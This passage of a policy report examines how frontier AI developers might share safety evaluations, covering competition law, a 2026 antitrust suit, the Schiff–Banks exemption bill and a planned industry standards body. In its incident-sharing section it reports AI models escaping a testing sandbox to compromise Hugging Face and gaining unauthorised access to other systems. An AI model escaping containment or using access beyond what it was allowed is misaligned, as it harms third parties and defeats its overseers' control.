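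The commercial motive is equally clear, because a student model can take customers from a teacher model that cost far more to develop. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using the Forum to exchange information about Chinese competitors' attempts to copy their models in breach of their terms of service. Such attempts could count as a threat under the 2025 agreement, which covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to models.

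Security is hard to separate from commercial protection. The Forum's brief treats distillation as authorised if a company does it internally or under a permissive open licence. This definition depends more on the owner's permission than on the danger, because a student model made legally from an open model can also lose the original's safeguards. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that developers largely accept distillation by researchers who are not trying to build a commercial competitor. By that standard, a start-up building a competitor would be a worse offender than a university laboratory, even if the start-up were more careful.

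One could separate the two motives by asking what the companies would do if they had nothing to lose. If they shared warnings only about copiers who threatened their sales, the security argument would look like an excuse. But they also exchange jailbreaks, which suggests that the security motive is real, since a jailbreak of Claude does Google no direct harm. Still, each company gains immediately from stopping copiers, who may move to OpenAI when Anthropic closes their accounts, so sharing warnings about them is probably one of the easiest kinds of cooperation to keep going.

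Measures against distillation could also interfere with safety testing. The Forum lists methods that copiers use, such as sending a model hard scientific questions, collecting its reasoning, and asking it to grade answers and explain the grades. It acknowledges that all of these methods also have harmless uses. Outside evaluators use them too, and an automatic detector may be unable to distinguish a rival running a virology test on Claude from one copying it. Developers that want to test each other's models would need a way to register evaluators in advance.

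### The Agentic AI Foundation

The same companies cooperate much more openly on connecting AI agents to other software. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following spring. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which also runs Automotive Grade Linux. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a project, and the payments company Block contributed an agent called goose.

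Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment. With MCP, it happens as follows:

1. The agent's software connects to a small program, called an MCP server, that the calendar company provides.
2. The software asks the server what it can do. The server returns a list of tools, such as "find event" and "move event", and the information each one needs.
3. The model chooses "move event" and supplies the appointment and the new time.
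4. The server makes the change and reports back to the model.

With a common protocol, a calendar company can write one server that works with agents running on Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. If five AI developers and 1,000 software companies needed a separate connection for each pairing, they would have to build 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 connections. With a common protocol, each company only has to add support once, for a total of 5 + 1,000 = 1,005 implementations.

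Companies join the foundation as paying members in several tiers. The top-tier members at its launch were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The governing board manages the budget, recruits members and admits new projects, but each project decides its own technical direction. MCP's maintainers take part as individuals, as people do at the IETF, and no company has a reserved seat among them. The lead maintainers, who can veto changes, had worked on MCP at Anthropic, so the company kept some influence over the protocol after giving it away.

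Unlike GENIVI, the foundation separates money from technical decisions, which would suit a body that writes safety tests. The largest companies would still have a lot of influence, because most people qualified to maintain such tests work for them.

The foundation also benefits from commercial pressure that no set of rules could create for safety testing. If OpenAI stopped supporting MCP, it would have to persuade those 1,000 software companies to build something just for ChatGPT, and its customers would notice within hours that their calendars no longer worked with it. Customers might never find out if OpenAI stopped running a shared safety test, so a safety consortium would need another way to keep the company in, such as a legal duty.

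### Seven forms of cooperation

In a November 2025 paper, Felstead distinguishes seven forms of cooperation between AI developers. He focuses on direct agreements between companies, which he expects to allow closer technical work and firmer commitments than an intermediary such as the Forum. The table compares his list with the cooperation that existed by late 2026.

| Form | What it involves | Did it exist by late 2026? |
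|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Developing and running standardised evaluations together | In part: the 2025 exercise and the Forum's datasets |
| Incident sharing | Telling each other about accidents and near misses | In part: the Forum's agreement covers flaws and threats |
| Information sharing | Exchanging safety methods, ways of measuring and good practice | Yes, through the Forum |
| Pooled resources | Sharing computing power for safety work | Money only; no known sharing of computers |
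| Joint models | Building models together for use in safety tests | No known example |
| Developmental pause | Stopping work if a model crosses a danger threshold | No |
| Standard-setting | Writing and adopting open technical standards for evaluations | Planned |

Felstead gives the 2025 exercise as his example of joint safety testing, but it does not fit his own definition because each company ran tests it had developed alone, and the companies had not standardised anything.

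Incident sharing became more pressing in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that every major AI developer had disclosed cyber incidents. In July OpenAI said its models had escaped a sandbox during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other systems after someone accidentally connected them to the internet. Both companies disclosed these accidents publicly, so their rivals learned of them too. A confidential channel would be most useful for near misses, since a company has no obvious reason to announce that its sandbox almost failed.

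The largest planned project is a joint standards body, SAFA. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. OpenAI had confirmed in September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

A pause is the most demanding form on the list and would depend on shared evaluations. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and on similar models. The other developers hear about the result and stop similar work too. They all resume only after someone has studied the danger and put precautions in place.

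The companies would first have to agree on what counts as failing. The developer that tests most thoroughly is also the most likely to find a danger and halt its own work, which gives companies a reason to test less. A coordinated pause weakens that incentive because rivals have to stop too and cannot overtake the developer that found the danger. But those rivals would then have a reason to dispute the test, and without a shared one they could easily argue that the failure was specific to the first company's model. By August 2026 the frontier developers had signed a joint letter about "pacing" their work, and OpenAI had paused some of its own, but Axios found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

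## What competition law allows

AI developers that paused together might break the law even if the pause made everyone safer. US competition (antitrust) law forbids rivals from agreeing to sell less or improve their products more slowly, but gives them much more freedom to write a test together. A shared evaluation body could end up both writing tests and coordinating limits on sales or development.

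### The rule of reason

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Almost any contract restrains someone, so the Supreme Court reads the Act as a ban on unreasonable restraints only. Judges usually apply the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition:

1. The person suing shows that the agreement substantially harmed competition, for example by raising prices, lowering quality or shutting out a rival.
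2. The companies then have to show that it also helped competition, perhaps by making their products work together.
3. The person suing can reply that the companies could have got the same benefit with less harm.

Courts usually skip these steps for agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. Such agreements are illegal "per se", or automatically, and the companies cannot defend them by arguing that the prices were fair or that they meant well. Lawyers call an agreement a "naked restraint" if it only suppresses competition.

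Courts normally judge standards work under the rule of reason because such work can make products better. If browser makers agree on how a web page dims a screen, their browsers become more useful, and the companies still compete on speed and everything else. If they also agreed at the same standards meeting not to release faster browsers before next year, a court would probably treat that agreement as a naked restraint, because the dimming standard doesn't need it.

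### Three Supreme Court cases

*Allied Tube* (1988) was about a packed vote. The National Fire Protection Association writes the National Electrical Code, which many American state and local governments adopt as law. The code approved steel tubes for electrical wiring. Indian Head, which made plastic tubes, proposed that the next edition approve those too. Steel companies paid for 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied Tube, the largest steel tube maker, recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife and staff who had nothing to do with electrical products. Organisers directed the voters by walkie-talkie, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

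Allied had kept to the association's rules. It argued that because governments adopt the code, its actions were in effect lobbying, which American companies may do together. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose members had money at stake. The Court accepted, however, that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on expert judgement and the procedure stops members with a stake in the result from biasing it. Equal votes would not be enough to protect a consortium for safety evaluations, because three developers could pay for dozens of friendly organisations to join and vote down a test that one of the developers expected to fail.

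*Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a company that used a safety code against a competitor. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. Hydrolevel sold a competing device with a short time delay, and in 1971 it won over an important customer.

A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. The company and the subcommittee's chairman planned an inquiry to the society, and the chairman drafted the reply, which implied that a device with a delay was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then showed customers the reply, which was on the society's letterhead. The Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had gained nothing and its leaders had not approved the scheme.

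An engineer employed by one developer who helped to interpret a shared safety test could do the same by declaring that a start-up's way of running the test does not count. The consortium therefore has a financial reason to stop people from ruling on their employers' competitors.

*Professional Engineers* (1978) matters most for an agreement to slow AI development. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, which prevented clients from comparing prices. It argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense without deciding whether the claim was true. Under the rule of reason, companies cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition is itself unreasonable, so if competition endangers the public, any exception has to come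 from Congress.

Safety can still matter indirectly in a competition case. A shared test that lets customers compare how well chatbots resist misuse counts as a benefit to competition because it gives developers another quality to compete on. Developers would have a much weaker defense if they argued that customers would buy dangerous models unless the companies agreed not to offer them.

### Statutes that limit damages

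A plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can usually recover three times the actual loss, plus legal costs. Two statutes reduce this liability for joint projects that notify the federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which extended a 1984 law on research, covers joint ventures in research, development, testing and production. Companies have 90 days after signing a written agreement to file a notice with their names and the venture's aims. Courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason, and anyone who wins a case over the notified work recovers only the actual loss. The Act does not protect exchanges of prices or other commercial information that the venture does not need.

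The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives similar protection to bodies that write standards. To qualify, a body needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. However, the Act expressly excludes the companies that take part in such a body from its definition of one.

Suppose a standards body and one of its members unlawfully shut a start-up out of the market and cost it $10 million. If the body had filed under the 2004 Act, it would owe at most $10 million, but the member could still owe $30 million. Companies would have to notify their joint work under the 1993 Act to protect themselves, though neither Act makes an illegal agreement legal.

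A body with three members would also struggle to show a balance of interests. The 1993 Act suits planned projects better than urgent conversations. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article in the online law journal Just Security, argues that notification will rarely help AI researchers because they need to exchange warnings quickly and without a formal contract.

### The European Union's conditions

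In 2023 the European Commission revised its guidelines on cooperation between competitors. A standards agreement will normally be lawful under them if it meets four conditions:

- Any competitor affected by the standard can take part in writing it.
- The procedure is transparent.
- Nobody has to comply with the standard.
- Anyone can get access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

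W3C easily meets these conditions. The Frontier Model Forum would probably fail the first because its membership is narrow. An agreement that fails a condition is not automatically illegal, but the Commission would examine its actual effects. The guidelines also sometimes allow a small group to work alone for a limited time to make quick progress, as long as all competitors can take part at the main stages.

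A safety consortium would find the third condition harder to meet, because a test that nobody has to run is of limited use. The consortium might ask developers to promise each other that they will run the shared tests and publish the results, but developers who made that promise would lose the easiest route to approval under EU law.

Technical cooperation between rivals can break competition law. Between 2009 and 2014, while BMW was building GENIVI, it discussed AdBlue, a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, with Volkswagen and Daimler at regular technical meetings. The companies agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills, so each knew that the others would not clean exhaust much better than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the arrangement.

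The Commission did not object to some of the carmakers' other joint work on AdBlue, including a standard filler neck and shared software for measuring out the fluid. Similarly, AI developers could share a safety test, but they could break the law if they agreed not to exceed its minimum requirements.

### Four things developers might do together

| Act | What it does to each company's independent choices | Likely treatment in the US | What lowers the risk |
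|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain a harness together | They build the same testing software | Rule of reason, and rarely a problem | An open licence |
| Exchange unreleased test results | Each learns what its rivals may launch, and when | Rule of reason; the details matter | An independent evaluator in between |
| Agree on a pass mark for release | They no longer decide alone which models are fit to sell | Probably the rule of reason, if the mark belongs to a genuine standard | Advice that companies are free to ignore |
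| Agree to slow development | They no longer decide alone how fast to improve | Possibly illegal per se | A law that applies to everyone |

Customers benefit when rivals make these choices separately. They lose almost nothing if developers share an evaluation harness, but they lose a great deal if developers agree on how fast to improve. The legal risk therefore increases from the top of the table to the bottom.

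A jointly developed evaluation harness looks like the kind of research that Congress wanted to encourage with the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. The main risk is that the harness's owners might deny a competitor access to it, and publishing the code removes most of that risk.

Exchanging results is riskier because a company can use them to judge when it will face less competition. Suppose Google learns in March that OpenAI's next model has failed a cyber test and won't be ready until September. Google could use the summer to test its own model more thoroughly, but it could also postpone an improvement or raise its prices, knowing that no rival model is about to be released. Customers could lose out even without any agreement between the two companies.

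Companies could reduce the competition-law risk of sharing results by sending them to an independent evaluator that passes on the safety problem without the model's name or launch date. Each company could also keep what it receives away from the people who set prices and plan products. In the 2025 exercise, Anthropic and OpenAI avoided much of this risk by testing models that were already on sale.

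The legal risk of a pass mark depends on what happens to a model that fails. In the earlier virology example, developers would be fairly safe if they published 40 as the score of a typical virologist and let each company decide what to do about a model that scores higher. If they all promised to hold back any model that scores more than 40 until it has extra safeguards, they would be agreeing on which products customers may buy. They could defend the promise as part of a technical standard, but they would need to show a benefit to competition as well as to safety. It would be harder to defend if large developers could meet the mark and a small open-weight developer could not.

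It would be even riskier for the companies to enforce the mark themselves. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computers to AI companies. If they refused to serve a developer that had not passed the evaluations, it could sue them for boycotting it. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), the Supreme Court allowed a similar suit by a gas burner maker to proceed. Utilities had refused to supply gas for its burners because the burners lacked a gas association's seal of approval.

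An agreement to slow development has no joint product to justify it. If three developers agreed to release a new model every 12 months instead of every six, their customers would wait longer and gain only greater safety, which is a weak defence under *Professional Engineers*. A court might still consider the companies' justifications under the rule of reason, since no American court seems to have faced an agreement quite like this. But according to Just Security, public safety arguments would probably do badly even there.

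The paper gives an example of a more limited agreement with the same problem. American developers might want to release new models only to trusted partners at first, so that Chinese companies could not copy them by distillation. If several developers have similar models, this works only if they all do it, because a copier needs access to just one. But agreeing to do this could look like agreeing to limit output.

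Each company may slow down on its own. The companies may also jointly ask Congress to slow all of them down, because the freedom to lobby covers genuine requests to a legislature, although it did not protect Allied Tube.

### The September 2026 lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down and put more work into safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with the proposals the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California.

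Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which gives subscribers less for their money. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* notes that the alleged agreement was public.

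The complaint traces the coordination back to July, when senior employees of several developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked for government support for a global effort to slow automated AI research. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, explains that the plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

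Plaintiffs have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Rivals who merely behave alike, or say they share an opinion, have not necessarily made one. Four leaders endorsing the same proposal on the same day is better evidence than most plaintiffs start with, but a court could read their posts as support for a policy they hoped the government would adopt.

They also have to show a loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month and that a slowdown makes the services worth 5% less for six months. The loss would be

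10,000,000 × $20 × 6 × 0.05 = $60 million,

which a court would triple to $180 million. But if the companies never actually slowed down, the loss is zero. Even if they did, the plaintiffs would need to estimate how good the models would otherwise have been, which is much harder than comparing prices before and after a price-fixing agreement.

No court appears to have ruled on these questions by early December 2026. The suit doesn't challenge any shared test, though company lawyers might well become more cautious about joint safety work while it is pending.

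### Requests for an exemption

Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem in his essay. He wrote that the government would not need to join the companies' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety rules but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The administration called this "moat-digging," implying that the companies want to protect their businesses from new competitors.

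In September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson was also sceptical, doubting the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. President Trump had already rejected the calls for regulation. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside the antitrust laws, because they could collude and stifle competition.

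Supporters of an exemption reply that the present law already prevents useful work. The Frontier Model Forum's director has said that, because of antitrust concerns, members were conservative about even discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security adds that employees of leading developers often say they do not cooperate more because their lawyers are cautious. This is plausible, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company stayed silent because of the law or because it did not want to help a rival. Just Security concedes that competition and personal rivalries may play a part.

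### The Schiff–Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had introduced a bill seven weeks before Amodei's essay. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six kinds of risk, including help with biological or cyber weapons, serious damage to critical infrastructure, theft of models by hostile states, and AI that escapes human oversight. It would exempt two kinds of cooperation from the antitrust laws:

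- Companies could exchange information or assistance to deal with one of these risks. Assistance includes software, data and staff.
- Companies could agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce one of these risks, if they first told the Justice Department in writing which risk they meant and what they planned to restrict.

A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for the purpose the exemption covers. It would also need internal controls on how it used what it learned from rivals. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop cooperation that was likely to make the listed risks worse overall.

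The bill would apply to all four acts in the table. A shared harness for biological tests would count as assistance, and developers could exchange unreleased results if they controlled who saw them. To set a binding pass mark or agree on a slowdown, companies would have to give the written notice, but they would not have to wait for the department's approval. "AI is moving too fast" would probably be too vague a reason to give in a notice. Slowing the automated AI research that worried the signatories in July might qualify, because AI that improves itself dangerously is one of the six risks.

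Much ordinary safety testing would fall outside the bill. Of the 12 hazards in AILuminate, MLCommons' shared chatbot test, only indiscriminate weapons clearly matches the bill's list. Developers who wanted to set a common pass mark for suicide advice or defamation would have to rely on existing law.

Proving an almost exclusive purpose could also be hard. A developer whose next model is late gains time to catch up by agreeing to a joint delay, whatever its safety team believes. Outsiders would have trouble spotting this because the department could not publish the companies' notices. The bill's exclusions for price-fixing and boycotts also apply only to the exchange of information, not to agreements on delay.

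A summary from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese distillation. It cites Anthropic's finding that Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Google supports the bill. The Just Security article does too, but its writers had drafted an earlier proposal on the subject and advised the sponsors. The article compares the bill with a 2015 law that let companies share information about cyber threats. The antitrust agencies had said 20 months earlier that such sharing was generally lawful, but some companies remained nervous, so Congress passed the law.

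The bill's sponsors also tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that they had at one stage secured a narrow version in the defence bill. Schiff and Banks's proposed text, the U.S. Senate's *SA 6561*, was at first only "ordered to lie on the table", meaning senators had filed it but not taken it up. Robert Latta, who leads the House version of the exemption bill, offered similar wording in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

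The separate bill has moved slowly. The U.S. House's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) had nine sponsors from both parties and went to the Judiciary Committee on 23 July. In late August, the bill tracker FastDemocracy showed no later action, and another tracker, PolicyRisk, still listed the Senate version as introduced. Neither version appears to have become law by early December.

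### Guidance from the agencies

The antitrust agencies could clarify the law without Congress. They published guidelines in 2000 on when competitors may work together, but withdrew them in December 2024. By July 2026 they were working on a replacement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), which asked a panel of antitrust experts what the new guidelines should contain. Several wanted the agencies to explain what information rivals may exchange and to restore "safe harbours", conditions under which companies can expect the agencies to leave them alone.

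The old guidelines had a safe harbour for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly exceed that, so restoring it would not help them much. They would gain more from specific guidance on, for example, how long to wait before sharing a test result, or who inside a company may see it.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of experts about AI. Most of the experts in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption from antitrust law but thought guidance would help. One noted that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that harm competition. Another thought a standards organisation might be able to address safety concerns under current law. Only one seemed open to a formal exemption.

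The panel disagreed on how far safety could count under the rule of reason. One expert cited *Professional Engineers* and warned that if the agencies accepted safety as an excuse for reducing competition, companies would soon offer other social benefits as excuses. The expert still preferred guidance to a statute, because the agencies can change guidance more easily when the technology changes.

Some practicing lawyers also think the companies have more freedom than they suggest. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. For instance, a company can ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a proposed plan. The answer often takes months, as Just Security points out, and does not stop customers from suing. That delay would matter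 little for an evaluation harness that developers expect to maintain for years, but it would make the procedure useless for an urgent warning about a jailbreak.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the exemption request "a ruse". It does not reject safety talks between the companies, and it suggests how to structure them until Washington provides better leadership. The suspicion is easier to justify for an agreement to slow down, which could protect the leading companies from competition, than for a shared evaluation harness. The companies could address part of the suspicion by starting with the harness, for which they probably need no exemption.

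## Who would control a shared evaluation body

Someone has to decide which changes go into an evaluation harness, even if anyone may copy it. Someone also has to decide which tests to add to a shared suite and which to retire, and those decisions can delay a company's launch. In late 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to give some of this work to SAFA, a standards body of their own.

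### From Hassabis's essay to SAFA

The plan began with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. On 14 July 2026 Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called for a US standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. It would work like this:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores high enough counts as "frontier-class", whatever country it comes from and whether or not its weights are open. All other models are exempt.
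2. The developer of a frontier-class model voluntarily submits it up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is at stake.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, developers have to pass them before they can release a frontier-class model in the United States.

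Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the evaluation body's funding. Developers would advise on the first tests, and the body would later write its own held-out ones. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He hoped the body would start operating before the end of the year.

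AI companies had a practical reason to want such a body. In June the US government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's most capable models, which Anthropic temporarily disabled. OpenAI then agreed to release GPT-5.6 only to partners that officials had vetted. There was no established procedure for either case.

Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. The new regulator would have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises FINRA. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's proposal. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei wanted a stronger body, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a model's release.

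The federal plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised the president against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang reportedly opposed it too (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

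On 24 September The Information reported that the companies would go ahead with a private regulator, without government oversight. Ten weeks earlier, the proposal had been for a federally supervised one. The companies do not appear to have launched the private regulator by early December.

### SAFA's tasks and what the founders had not decided

李 lists four tasks for SAFA:

- It would support third-party testing of models before release.
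- It would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would work out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made.
- It would decide who is qualified to act as an independent auditor.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA would run tests itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some frontier models, and the United States has also had a classified benchmarking process since June, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Some members of the group doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up and wanted SAFA to add its own tests. It was unclear how CAISI and SAFA would divide the work.

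OpenAI has also backed other bodies. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls for a stronger CAISI and welcomes Appia, a project to write open specifications that third parties can use to check AI systems. If a shared evaluation body operated alongside these two, a developer might have to prepare for three overlapping sets of checks.

Membership was also open. The group did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or most open-source developers, but SAFA's standards could later apply to their models if the models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks that SAFA itself would choose. Stan adds that nobody had set out what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules.

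The possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. For scientific adviser, the group had considered Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

### How FINRA differs from a consortium

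FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body through which an industry sets and enforces rules for its own members. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit that is funded by members' fees, licenses people who sell securities, monitors the markets for manipulation and settles disputes. Like W3C and GENIVI, it is private and industry-funded, but it has three things they never had.

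| | W3C | GENIVI | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do firms have to join? | No | No | Yes, if they trade securities for the public | No |
| What can it do to a firm that ignores its rules? | Very little | Withhold its compliance mark | Fine, suspend or expel it | Undecided |
| Which government agency supervises it? | None | None | The SEC | None |

Brokers take FINRA's fines seriously because FINRA can also expel them, which would bar them from doing business with the public. This is a great deal of power for a private body, so the SEC supervises how FINRA uses it. When FINRA wanted to change two rules on how brokers help companies raise money, for example, it had to file the changes with the SEC, which published them in its *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026).

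Membership in SAFA would be voluntary, no government would supervise it, and it might have no power to discipline anyone. A founder that disliked a test result could leave and keep selling its models. Customers might make leaving expensive, as carmakers did when they asked suppliers for GENIVI's mark, but so far nobody has said they would. Without government supervision, the founders would also be more exposed to antitrust claims.

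Congress could give an AI body FINRA's powers, but a private regulator with those powers might face a constitutional challenge. Law professor Kevin Frazier examines this problem in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

FINRA has not always used its powers vigorously. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, as saying that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to obey the rules. In the first year that FINRA could label risky brokers "restricted", it labelled none, though SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it may be inclined to see more wrongdoing than FINRA does, but the gap between their counts is large.

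Steele (2026) concludes in a Roosevelt Institute article on financial crises that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

Supervision by the SEC helped give the public more seats than the industry on FINRA's board. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), the board has 22 to 25 seats, with ten for the industry, one for the chief executive, and the remaining 11 to 14 for members of the public. This arrangement goes back to a 1996 case in which the SEC found that firms trading on the Nasdaq stock market had exercised undue influence over FINRA's predecessor.

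In November 2026 FINRA asked to reverse the rules requiring a public majority on its board, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement Action* (2026). Industry members would outnumber public members by one or two. The smallest board the plan allows would have seven industry members, five public members and the chief executive. FINRA argues that its predecessor's sale of Nasdaq in 2006 removed the old conflict of interest, and that the new board would make better use of industry expertise.

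FINRA had to propose the change in public and needs the SEC's approval to make it. If SAFA started with an independent majority, its founders might be able to end that majority without anyone else's approval.

### A founder's model fails a test

The hardest decision for a shared body may be when to retire a test. Hassabis suggested updating the suite perhaps every quarter and dropping benchmarks that are out of date or saturated, meaning that nearly every model scores close to the top. But a company whose model has just failed a test also has a reason to call it out of date.

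Suppose one of SAFA's founders runs the virology test from the earlier example on a new model. The test has 100 questions, and the founder must add safeguards before release if the model scores above 40. The model scores 55. The founder says that 30 of the questions have leaked onto the internet, that the model has memorised the answers, and that SAFA should retire the test.

This could be true, and the total score cannot settle it. These invented results both add up to 55:

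| | 30 leaked questions | 70 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| The founder is right | 27 correct (90%) | 28 correct (40%) |
| The founder is wrong | 17 correct (57%) | 38 correct (54%) |

In the first case, the model does no better than a typical virologist on questions it has not seen. In the second, it does well on both sets and the leak hardly matters. Even in the first case, retiring the test would be premature, because chance alone could easily move a score on 70 questions by six percentage points in either direction, so the model's true ability might be above the threshold. Writing 30 new questions and testing the model again would be safer.

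Anyone checking the founder's claim would need the model's individual answers and a list of the leaked questions, and preferably a search of the training data. Four kinds of holder would differ in their ability to do this.

| Holder | Who decides | What they know | What restrains self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers | The founders' representatives | Their own training data, but not their rivals' | Rivals' votes |
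| A neutral foundation | Its staff or a technical committee | Every model's answers, but no training data | It has no model to sell |
| Independent evaluators | The organisation that wrote the test | Whatever the developer lets them see | Other evaluators can disagree publicly |
| A government institute | Officials | Classified information about threats | The law and questions from legislators |

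#### The developers

If the three founders held the test, the other two might seem likely to defend it, since a delay for one company helps its rivals. But they also have to think about their own next models. Suppose that the delay would bring each rival $100 million in extra sales, and that a rival would lose $300 million if its own next model later failed the same test. If p is the probability of that failure, keeping the test is worth

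$100 million − p × $300 million

to the rival. It does better by voting to retire the test if p is more than one-third. Leading models have similar abilities, so a company that has just watched a rival's model fail may well expect its own to be next. The founders would then be most tempted to retire a test just as their models were becoming dangerous enough to fail it. Barring the company concerned from voting would not help, because the others have the same interest.

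The founders' incentives change when an outsider's model fails. If their own models are in almost no danger of failing, they gain by keeping the test even if it is faulty. Honest engineers may ignore this incentive, and a founder caught protecting itself would damage its reputation. Still, the rival founders' interests would often agree in such cases, so the body would be less able to rely on them to check each other.

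#### A neutral foundation

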